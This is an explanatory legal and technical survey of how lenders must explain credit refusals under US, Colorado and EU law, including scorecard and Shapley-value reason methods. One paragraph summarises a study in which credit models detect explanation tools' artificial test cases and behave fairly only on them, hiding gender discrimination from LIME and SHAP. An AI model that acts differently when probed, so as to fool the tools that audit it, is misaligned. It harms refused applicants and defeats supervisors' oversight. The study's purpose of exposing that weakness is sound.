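When an applicant is refused because of a model's score, the lender can give as reasons only factors that the model scored, and it can't leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. The CFPB's example is the age of the applicant's car. If that counted heavily against the applicant, the notice must say "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain the connection, or even say whether the car was too old or too new.

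An officer who refuses an applicant with a passing score can't give the score as the reason. If an applicant has a passing score of 680 but the officer refuses the loan because a letter in the file says the applicant's job ends next month, the notice has to refer to the job. Giving "credit history" as the reason would be false, because the applicant's credit history was acceptable.

Under Regulation B, when a person rather than a scoring system decides to refuse credit, the reasons given must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. A gut feeling, which one German lender accepts as grounds for refusal, is therefore not enough. An American officer with a bad feeling about an application has to find what in the record caused it or approve the loan. The loan officer in the German study who refused a business because of an old default in its sector would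 have to give the sector as the reason, not the firm's accounts.

When an officer refuses an applicant in the referral band, the notice must include reasons from both the score and the officer's judgment. An applicant at 590, for example, missed automatic approval because of the score, and the officer then refused the loan. If card use and a short credit history lowered the score, and the officer was also worried about irregular income, the notice should list all three. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so the lender may have to leave out some from both sources.

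The officer therefore needs to see what lowered the score as well as the score itself. Many lenders could fail this test without noticing. A busy officer who is inclined to trust the score may refuse a referred applicant mainly because 590 looks low, then search the file for a respectable reason to enter in the system. The notice would be specific and plausible, but it would misstate why the officer refused the applicant. An examiner who later read the file would be unlikely to discover this.

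The commentary has no example for the common case in which an applicant fails the score and an officer considers a low-side override but decides against it. If nothing else the officer looked at affected the decision, it seems right to list only the scored factors as reasons. If the officer would have approved the loan but for something else in the file, the logic of the referral band suggests listing that too.

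### Working out the reasons on a scorecard

When a score is a sum of points, every factor contributes to the total, so it isn't obvious which ones caused a low score. The commentary accepts two methods of identifying them. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cutoff, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

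Take a scorecard with four factors. The applicant has 125 points in total, and applicants near the cutoff average 160.

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 20 | 45 | **25** | 35 | 15 |
| Age of accounts | 30 | 40 | 10 | 50 | **20** |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 28 | 3 | 27 | 2 |
| Income | 50 | 47 | −3 | 45 | −5 |
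| Total | 125 | 160 | 35 | 157 | 32 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant's main problem is credit utilisation, the share of their credit limits that they use, but compared with all applicants it is the age of their accounts. This is because people near this cutoff tend to have newer accounts than the average applicant and make up for it by using less of their credit. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore lawfully give the same person different main reasons for refusal.

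The comparison with people near the cutoff is probably more useful to somebody who wants to be approved next time. Borrowers can pay down a card in a few months, but they can only wait for an account to get older. Even so, fixing the main reason for refusal may not be enough. If this applicant raised their utilisation points to 45, their total would be 150, still 10 short of the people who just passed, so they would also need older accounts.

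The choice of method matters little in a scorecard this small, because a notice that lists two reasons would name utilisation and account age either way, and the commentary doesn't require the ECOA reasons to be in any order. But real scorecards can have a dozen or more factors, and the method then affects which ones are listed. The lender also has to decide which reasons count as principal. Recent inquiries lowered this applicant's score by only two or three points, and adding them to fill up the list would distract the applicant. Income shouldn't be listed, even though many people would expect it to be, because the applicant did better than average on it.

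Lenders can use other methods if the results are substantially similar. This rules out, for example, comparing the applicant's points with the highest possible points for each factor. With maximums of 60 for utilisation, 70 for account age, 30 for inquiries and 100 for income, the applicant's shortfalls would be 40, 40, 5 and 50, and income would become the main reason. The lender would be telling someone with above-average income that income was the problem, only because the scorecard gives many points for high incomes.

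### Shapley values for machine-learning models

On a scorecard, a given level of credit utilisation earns the same number of points whatever else is true of the applicant. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so there are no fixed point values to compare. Many lenders instead use Shapley values, which are based on a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players.

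The method starts from a reference applicant and changes one factor at a time to the real applicant's value, recording how much the model's output moves at each step. The order of the changes affects the size of each step, so the method uses every possible order and takes the average:

Shapley value of a factor = average, over all orders, of (output after changing the factor − output just before).

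Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a probability of default above 15%, and its model gives the reference applicant 10%. The real applicant differs only in having heavy card use and a short credit history, and the model gives them 26%. Heavy card use alone would raise the figure to 14%, and a short history alone would raise it to 12%, so neither would have led to a refusal by itself.

- If card use changes first, it adds 4 points (10% to 14%), and the short history then adds 12 (14% to 26%).
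- If the history changes first, it adds 2 points (10% to 12%), and card use then adds 14 (12% to 26%).

The Shapley value of card use is the average of 4 and 14, or 9 points. For the short history, it is the average of 12 and 2, or 7 points. They sum to 16, the gap between the applicant and the reference. The method's main attraction is that it accounts for the whole gap and gives each factor a share of the interaction between them.

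On an ordinary scorecard, factors don't interact, so the order in which they are added makes no difference. Each factor's Shapley value is the applicant's shortfall on that factor against the reference group's average. The two methods in the commentary are therefore Shapley values with different reference groups. Lenders that use machine learning also have to choose whether to compare an applicant with those who just passed or with everyone, and the choice can likewise change the main reason for refusal. Shapley values can't settle this choice, because the lender has to make it before calculating them.

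Reasons are also harder to calculate than with a scorecard. With two factors, the lender needs the model's output for four combinations, but with 30 it needs more than a billion. Software either uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model or estimates each factor's contribution from a sample of combinations. If the fourth and fifth reasons have nearly equal contributions, a sampled estimate may put a different one on the notice each time the software runs.

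Overlapping factors are a more serious problem. Suppose an applicant's card debts raise the predicted risk by 8 points, and the model measures them twice, as utilisation and as total card balance. Shapley values would typically give about 4 points to each. If recent inquiries added 5 points, they would rank first, even though the card debts raised the risk more. A lender can fix this by adding up related factors before ranking them, but someone has to decide which factors belong together.

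Changing one factor at a time can also produce applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 22-year-old with a 25-year-old credit card. The model wasn't trained on anyone like that, so its output for them means little, but it still goes into the average.

### Are the explanations faithful?

An explanation is faithful if the factors it lists are the ones that affected the model's prediction. A lender can test this by resetting those factors to their reference values, running the model again and checking that the predicted risk falls by more than when it resets factors the explanation left out. In the example, resetting card use lowers the risk to 12%, and resetting the history lowers it to 14%. Either change alone would turn the refusal into an approval, so both are good reasons.

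For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the US nonprofit FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools on credit models with adverse action notices in mind. Some tools reliably identified the important factors, but quality varied and no single tool was best for every purpose. Lenders who test their tools can therefore find reliable ones, but those who simply install a popular package cannot assume that its output is right.

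*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model can be built to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP are widely used explanation tools, and SHAP is based on Shapley values. Both generate artificial cases, including the impossible applicants described above. The paper's models detected these cases and treated them fairly while discriminating against real people. In one test on German credit data, the model decided by gender, but the tools often pointed to harmless factors instead. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. An ordinary lender is unlikely to build such a model, but the experiment means that a supervisor can't treat a lender's explanations as proof of how its model works, and would need to test the model itself.

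A lender can rank the factors behind a refusal accurately and still explain them badly. A model may use hundreds of factors with names that mean nothing to an applicant, so the lender has to match each one to a phrase. A more general phrase tells the applicant less, and a phrase that describes a related factor instead is false. The same problems can arise if a language model drafts the notice.

### The CFPB's 2022 and 2023 circulars

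The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which explain its reading of the law to the agencies that enforce it. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too opaque to yield them. A lender that can't give accurate reasons can't use the model to make credit decisions, and not understanding its own model is no defence. A footnote adds that tools such as Shapley values only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models.

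The second circular, 2023-03, covers the sample forms that come with Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. The version in the Federal Register (2024) explains that lenders can't just tick the closest reason on the list. If a model rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender sees profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the notice may have to mention the type of shop or its location.

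The shopping example comes from a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit limits partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center, which supports lawyers who represent consumers, counted 67 in total (NCLC, 2025). The agency gave three reasons in its notice (Federal Register, 2025). It wanted to issue guidance only where that reduces the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement and so needed less guidance, and it saw no good reason for anyone to have relied on documents that were not binding. It said that the withdrawal was not necessarily final and that it might reissue some guidance after a review,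 but it does not appear to have reissued either circular.

The CFPB complained that much of its guidance had gone beyond the statutes, but its examples concerned other documents, and it didn't argue that these two circulars were wrong. The circulars largely restated rules that remain in force, as the table shows.

| Point in the circulars | Does it rest on rules still in force? |
|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific and describe factors actually scored | Yes, Regulation B and its commentary |
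| A surprising factor must be disclosed if it was a principal reason | Yes, the commentary |
| Ticking the closest reason on the sample form isn't enough | Yes, the commentary on the forms |
| An opaque model is no excuse | Not in so many words, but the rules have no exception for complex models |
| Lenders must be able to validate approximate explanations | No, this was the CFPB's inference from the accuracy requirement |
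| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague | No, this was the CFPB's application of the specificity requirement |

A lender can therefore learn most of what it must do from the commentary, which dates from well before machine learning became common in lending. The lender no longer has the CFPB's view of the hard cases. A lawyer for a refused applicant can still make the arguments in the circulars, and a court may find them persuasive, but the lawyer can't present them as the agency's current position.

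The practical change is in enforcement. The CFPB said in the same notice that it would limit itself to the enforcement that statutes require and would not prioritize cases against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. The Federal Trade Commission, bank supervisors and the states can also enforce parts of this law, and refused applicants can sue under ECOA. But applicants can hardly sue over a false reason unless they know it is false, and only the lender can rerun the model to check.

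NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The group argued in November 2026 that the OCC's AI framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons. National banks must give reasons regardless of that framework, so the complaint is really about whether examiners will look for violations.

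### The 2026 amendments to Regulation B

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule amending Regulation B, and the rule took effect on 21 July. It ended liability under the regulation for disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms a protected group, and made two other major changes.

The first change narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. Regulation B used to prohibit statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying on a ground such as race, and the commentary extended this to acts and practices. The new rule covers only statements, including images, that the lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms on such a ground. This matters for the duty to give reasons because someone who is put off before applying never receives a notice.

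The other change restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for groups that have had trouble getting credit. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible, and they face stricter requirements for the programmes they keep.

The rule did not change lenders' duty to notify refused applicants. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* strongly criticizes the amendments, but it lists section 1002.9 among the provisions that remain unchanged, along with the rule on keeping records. The CFPB's own summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to notices either. A lender that refused someone in August 2026 therefore had to give them the same reasons, within the same time, as it would have in March.

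In a separate rule of 1 May 2026, the CFPB removed the reasons for denial, along with pricing, from the small-business lending data that lenders must report under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A refused café owner can still get the reasons for their own case, but researchers and officials will not be able to use these reports to compare the reasons that different lenders give, or to notice that one lender gives nearly everyone it refuses the same reason.

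A federal court may strike down the April rule. Two nonprofit organisations and two fair-lending consultancies sued in Washington on 27 May, arguing that the CFPB exceeded its authority and did not follow the required procedures, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that by late August the plaintiffs had amended their complaint and the case was on a long schedule. The notice duty should remain the same whoever wins, because the rule didn't change section 1002.9.

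### Colorado and other state laws

Some states want to give people more than a list of reasons when software helps make an important decision about them. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

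Colorado's new law applies to automated decision-making technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision". *Colorado Enacts Replacement for Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026), an alert from the debt-collection trade association RMAI, quotes the definition, which includes decisions about a person's access to a financial or lending service. The words "materially influence" suggest that the law can still apply when a loan officer is involved in the decision. If an officer refuses a referred applicant after reading a score of 590, the score probably materially influenced the decision.

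Colorado's 2024 AI law would have let banks comply by following similar federal rules. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, the new law drops the conditional exemptions for federally regulated companies. It also drops most of the old law's requirements for risk management and impact assessments, and focuses on what affected people can know and do.

A lender must tell consumers that it uses automated decision technology and give them further information within 30 days of an adverse outcome. Consumers can ask for the personal data behind the decision and have factual errors corrected. They can also request reconsideration of the decision and meaningful human review, which means review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome.

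Federal law has no equivalent right to human review. A fully automated American lender could refuse the retiring husband in the German study, who had a severance payment but no salary, and send an accurate notice giving income as the reason. Being able to correct the data wouldn't necessarily help him, because the data would be right. In Colorado, he could ask for a person to look at the severance agreement.

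However, lenders need to offer human review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. Under rules that Colorado's Department of Law adopted on 19 November, the relevant factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and whether qualified staff are available (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A lender that refuses a review on these grounds must support its decision with specific evidence.

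The staffing factor could favour the lenders that automated most. A bank with a team of underwriters can hardly argue that nobody is available, but a company whose software approves nearly all its loans may have few people who could review a refusal. The attorney general's reading of the rules will probably determine whether that is a good excuse or a result of the company's own choices. For large loans, the potential harm favours requiring a review, because a wrongly refused mortgage costs the applicant far more than an hour of an underwriter's time costs the lender.

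Lenders that already send federal notices may not need a separate one for Colorado. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that a lender that sends the notice required by ECOA, and by the FCRA where it applies, meets the state's notice and disclosure duties for the same decision. Under the November rules, however, the federal notice must also satisfy the state's requirements. Relying on the federal notice may save lenders little work, since they have to check it against both sets of rules, and careful lenders will probably add a paragraph about automated technology and the right to human review.

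The rules also count loan servicing and debt collection as financial or lending services, so the law may cover software that helps decide whether a struggling borrower gets a new repayment plan.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, but the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, notes that until 2030 the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that the 60-day period applies to violations a company can cure, not to known or repeated ones, and that consumers can't sue over these duties. A Coloradan who asks for human review and hears nothing can complain to the state, while one who gets a false reason for a refusal can sue under ECOA.

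It is uncertain when enforcement will begin. The National Law Review reported after the November rules that a federal court order was still temporarily restricting enforcement while litigation continued. A lender could therefore have legal duties in January 2027 that nobody can yet enforce.

Other states have taken different approaches. California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025 that cover lending, with a compliance date of 1 January 2027. The rules will not apply to every loan file, because the state's privacy statute exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law. Illinois used discrimination law, enacting a disparate-impact standard for credit decisions in 2026. A national lender using one model may therefore have to give different information to two applicants with identical scores, and offer only one of them the chance to talk to a person.

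## Human review and explanation rights in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The right to human review that Colorado is about to introduce has existed in the European Union since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and gives the people affected a right to human intervention. It is less clear whether the article covers decisions that a loan officer makes using a model score. Since 2023 the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the article more broadly, and a new directive on consumer credit goes further. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has loosened its own version.

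### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice treats this right as a ban, so a lender can violate it even if the applicant never objects.

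The ban has three exceptions. Software can decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The lender must then provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Even under an exception, the decision can't normally use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

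All three exceptions are awkward for lenders. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, by Boardman and Lölfing, points out that consent is a weak basis because people don't give it freely if they would lose out by refusing. Boardman and Lölfing think a lender could argue that automation is necessary for the contract, but an applicant can reply that an officer could have read the file. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 to rule out this reply.

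The remaining exception requires a law that authorises automated decisions. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, says that Austria's consumer and mortgage credit laws probably meet this condition because they regulate how lenders assess creditworthiness.

A lender can also avoid Article 22 by involving a person, since the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. European data protection authorities agreed guidelines in 2018 to stop lenders from doing this with a token employee. As Wendehorst and Dorffner explain, the reviewer must have the training and authority to depart from the software's suggestion. But many lawyers thought that Article 22 stopped applying once a person could examine each case, even if automation bias led that person to accept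 almost every suggestion.

On that view, if an officer had the power to approve an applicant who scored 590 but glanced at the score and refused, the refusal was a human decision. The applicant therefore lacked rights they would have had if the same refusal had come from software.

### The Schufa judgment

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in a case about Schufa, the German credit bureau. Noguera (2024) reprints the judgment with a commentary in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from Schufa. She asked the bureau to send her the data it held and erase entries she said were wrong.

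Schufa told her that her score was 85.96% and described in broad terms how it calculates scores. It refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and added that its customers made the lending decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

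On 7 December 2023 the Court answered that it is, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure". The Court read this broadly enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
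- **It must be solely automated.** Everyone in the case accepted that Schufa's scoring was profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.
- **It must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though Schufa lent no money.

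The Court also considered what would happen if the score were only a preparatory step. Schufa would not have to explain its method, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculates it. The applicant would then have a right to an explanation that nobody could be required to provide, which was roughly the situation OQ was in.

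Under the judgment, Schufa's scoring was lawful only if it fell under one of the exceptions to the ban. The Wiesbaden court thought the only candidate was a section of Germany's data protection act. That section regulates how companies use scores and doesn't mention how bureaus create them. The Court of Justice didn't find that Schufa had broken the law. It left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether that section was a valid legal basis, and warned that without one Schufa would be breaching the ban.

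### Officers who nearly always follow the score

Noguera notes that a bank employee made the final decision in the Schufa case. Before that case, companies had generally understood that a person at the last step kept the whole process outside Article 22. An officer's approval of the outcome no longer keeps the score outside it.

The Court ruled on the bureau's score and only assumed that the bank's own refusal might also fall under Article 22. The older test therefore still applies to the bank, and it depends on whether the officer had the training and authority to disagree with the score. At a German bank where staff are supposed to reject applicants with a red light, an employee who has no power to do otherwise is not making a human decision, but one who can approve a red case, and sometimes does after reading the file, probably is.

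The two tests can give different answers about the same file. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applicants with a low bureau score and each approve 20 of them. Officers at the first bank read every file and usually agree with the score, while officers at the second refuse nearly everyone without reading the files. Both banks refuse 98%, so the bureau's score is probably a decision in both cases, but only the first bank can defend its refusals as human decisions.

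Careful officers will often agree with an accurate score, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that officers have stopped thinking. Researchers have measured how often reviewers depart from scores, but no court has set a rate of agreement at which a lender begins to "draw strongly" on a score.

The judgment is harder to apply when a bank calculates the score itself. The argument about a gap in protection is weaker because the bank has the model and can explain it. But the Court's reading of "decision" doesn't depend on how many companies are involved, so a refused applicant could argue that an internal rating is a decision if officers nearly always follow it. The bank could answer that the rating and the officer's review are parts of one process, which a person completes. The bank's argument fits the wording of Article 22 better, but it fails if the review is a formality.

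A bank whose officers nearly always follow the score can either give them real freedom to disagree or accept that Article 22 applies and provide its safeguards. The second option will often be cheaper. If a bank refuses 10,000 people a year, spending ten minutes on each file would take about 1,670 hours. If 5% of those people asked for human intervention and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take only 250 hours, and the reviewers could also consider the applicants' own accounts. But the other 9,500 refusals would go unexamined, including those of people who were wrongly refused and didn't know they could ask for a review.

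### A test that depends on how banks behave

The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score almost always leads to a refusal. Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) welcomes the result but criticises this step. The same Schufa score can be a decision when one bank uses it as the only criterion and not a decision when another weighs it with other evidence. If the second bank in the earlier example approved 400 of its 1,000 low-scoring applicants, Schufa would have different duties towards the two banks' applicants, although it had treated them the same way.

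The GDPR requires companies to tell people in advance about automated decisions, so a credit bureau would have to know how its customers will use a score before it calculates one. The bureau may have no way of knowing this, and landlords, employers and insurers may use the scores as well as lenders. Genicot suggests treating every bureau score as a decision, and points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which entitles consumers to their score and the key factors behind it whatever a lender does with it.

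Boardman and Lölfing dispute the finding, calling it a "questionable premise". In their experience, credit bureaus' contracts usually forbid lenders to decide on the score alone and require them to consider other factors. If lenders comply, the judgment applies to fewer cases than regulators have suggested. However, the Wiesbaden court was describing what banks do, and a contract clause doesn't help an applicant if the loan officer ignores it.

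The interviews by Züger and colleagues partly support the lawyers. The German banks also used their own account data, so a poor Schufa score need not decide the outcome for an existing customer whose account looks healthy. A bank has no such data on a new customer, so the score probably matters more. This suggests one bank could draw strongly on the score for some applicants and not for others, which makes the test even harder for a bureau to apply.

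Treating every score as a decision would be simpler for bureaus and applicants, but it would require a legal basis and safeguards even for scores that hardly matter. The Court's test avoids this requirement but leaves applicants to prove how a bank uses scores, which only the bank knows.

### What an explanation must contain

The next judgment dealt with what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, her credit score was actually good. An Austrian court found that the bureau had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR lets people request after an automated decision.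 The court enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice what the bureau had to tell her.

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The explanation must also be concise and easily accessible, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Its purpose is to let the person challenge the decision.

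The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This goes beyond an American adverse action notice, which lists the main reasons but doesn't have to explain what would have been enough for approval. In the earlier scorecard example, a notice could correctly list credit utilisation and age of accounts as the reasons. The Court's suggested explanation would also tell the applicant that using less credit would probably not be enough on its own.

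A lender may have to choose between several such explanations. In the earlier machine-learning example, either lower card use or a longer credit history would have led to an approval. Mentioning only the credit history would be accurate but not very helpful, because the applicant can reduce their card use much sooner than they can build a longer history.

Schufa had refused to explain its weights, claiming they were trade secrets, and the 2025 judgment limits that defence. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. An Austrian provision had excluded access as a general rule whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the judgment doesn't allow national laws to do that.

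The judgment also settled much of an older dispute over whether people can demand an explanation of their own case. The GDPR's preamble mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but Article 22 lists only the rights to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision, so some lawyers had concluded that no such right existed. The Court based the right to an explanation on the right of access in Article 15. Unlike an American lender, a European company can wait until the person asks, and it then normally has a month to answer.

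Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to tell its members about it. Later in 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several people with good credit standing, and the company had not properly answered them when they asked why. Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for giving a customer only general information about its scoring after a similar refusal. Both authorities imposed the fines for poor explanations and did not have to show that the applicants should have been approved.

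### The new Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225, adopted in 2023) applies whenever an assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness *involves* the automated processing of personal data, so the argument over the word "solely" does not arise. An applicant whose loan officer looked at a score therefore has the same rights as one refused by software, and doesn't have to prove how strongly the officer relied on it.

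The directive's right to "human intervention" has three parts. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can give the lender their own point of view, and they can ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Lenders must tell consumers about these rights.

The retiring husband in the German study would gain most from the review, because he could ask the bank to reconsider its decision in light of the severance agreement, though the bank could still refuse him.

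Article 18 doesn't say who must carry out the review. A bank could apparently give the file back to the officer who refused it, and that officer may be reluctant to admit a mistake. The article also doesn't set a minimum time for the review or require the reviewer to see more than the first officer saw. National legislators, supervisors and courts will have to decide how much a review must involve.

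As Wendehorst and Dorffner describe, the directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and to verify that information appropriately. Lenders can't use the sensitive categories of data that the GDPR protects, or information from social networks. A reviewer who discovers that such data influenced the score has a reason to set the score aside, even if it predicts default well.

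The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, but not ordinary mortgages. It includes many small loans and "buy now, pay later" arrangements that the previous directive left out. EU countries had to pass laws implementing it by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. France issued its rules in September 2025, but Austria was still rewriting its consumer credit act when Wendehorst and Dorffner wrote their opinion that year.

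Until a country transposes the directive into national law, consumers there normally can't enforce it against a private bank, because a directive is addressed to governments. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't create a review procedure that no statute provides. Meanwhile, consumers have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and prove that the decision was automated.

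### The AI Act's duties for credit scoring

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates credit-scoring systems before anyone applies, while the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive mostly help applicants after a refusal. The Act classifies AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The Polish news site Dziennik.pl explains that the high-risk category can include a score that a credit bureau produces and passes to a bank. A chatbot that only explains the terms on an application form is outside the category.

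The act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people from what counts as AI, so some of the German banks' rule-based software may fall outside the act. The GDPR would still cover it, because Article 22 applies to automated processing of any kind. Dziennik.pl advises banks to identify every model in the credit process and to separate ordinary rules from AI systems.

The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The bank that uses the system, called the deployer, has its own duties:

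- It must follow the provider's instructions and check the input data that it controls.
- It must appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system.
- It must monitor how the system works and keep the logs that it generates automatically, generally for at least six months.
- It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them.

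A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer. A bank that buys a model can't rely entirely on the seller's certificate, because the bank chooses the cutoffs and data sources, which may not suit its customers.

The act's provisions on human oversight address automation bias by name. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. An officer could have all these abilities and still never disagree with the score, and the act doesn't set a rate of disagreement that a bank must reach. A quota would be a bad idea, since officers could meet it by overturning good recommendations.

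### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes credit scoring. The delay covers the first three sections of the act's Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of providers and deployers. According to the preamble, the EU postponed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce them were late.

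The act will apply to high-risk systems already in use on 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems that public authorities use follow a separate rule. This amendment may matter more to lenders than the new date, because a bank could put a scoring model into service in November 2027 and remain outside these duties for as long as it did not significantly change the design. Most lenders update their models regularly, so the exemption may not last long, but banks and regulators will probably disagree about whether refitting a model on newer data counts as a significant change.

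Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online version of the text. The affected person has a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a human is involved in the decision.

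It isn't clear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. Before the delay, Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for companies, confirms that provisions that weren't postponed apply from that date. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the article that defines them doesn't apply until December 2027. Banks can argue that the right has no effect until then. They can also cite the exemption for existing systems, an argument that could outlast the delay.

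Even after 2027, the AI Act's right to an explanation may add little for borrowers, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, it will remain secondary to the GDPR. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree that the Schufa judgment removed much of the need for it. But they argue that legislators must have intended it to add something, and they would apply it to any use of AI that could substantially influence the outcome. The act's preamble is narrower, referring to decisions based predominantly on the system's output.

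If their reading is right, mortgage applicants could be the main beneficiaries in lending. Suppose an officer carefully reviews a mortgage application, takes an AI score into account and refuses it. Article 22 doesn't apply because a person made the decision, and the Consumer Credit Directive doesn't cover mortgages. Article 86 would still let the applicant ask what part the score played.

To use the right, an applicant also has to know that the lender used AI. Lenders will have a duty to tell applicants, but it doesn't start until December 2027 either, and a bank may neglect it. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that if there are objective signs of AI use, such as its being common in the industry, the lender should have to give some account of how it reached its decision. Otherwise, an applicant who strongly suspected AI use but had no evidence couldn't use the right.

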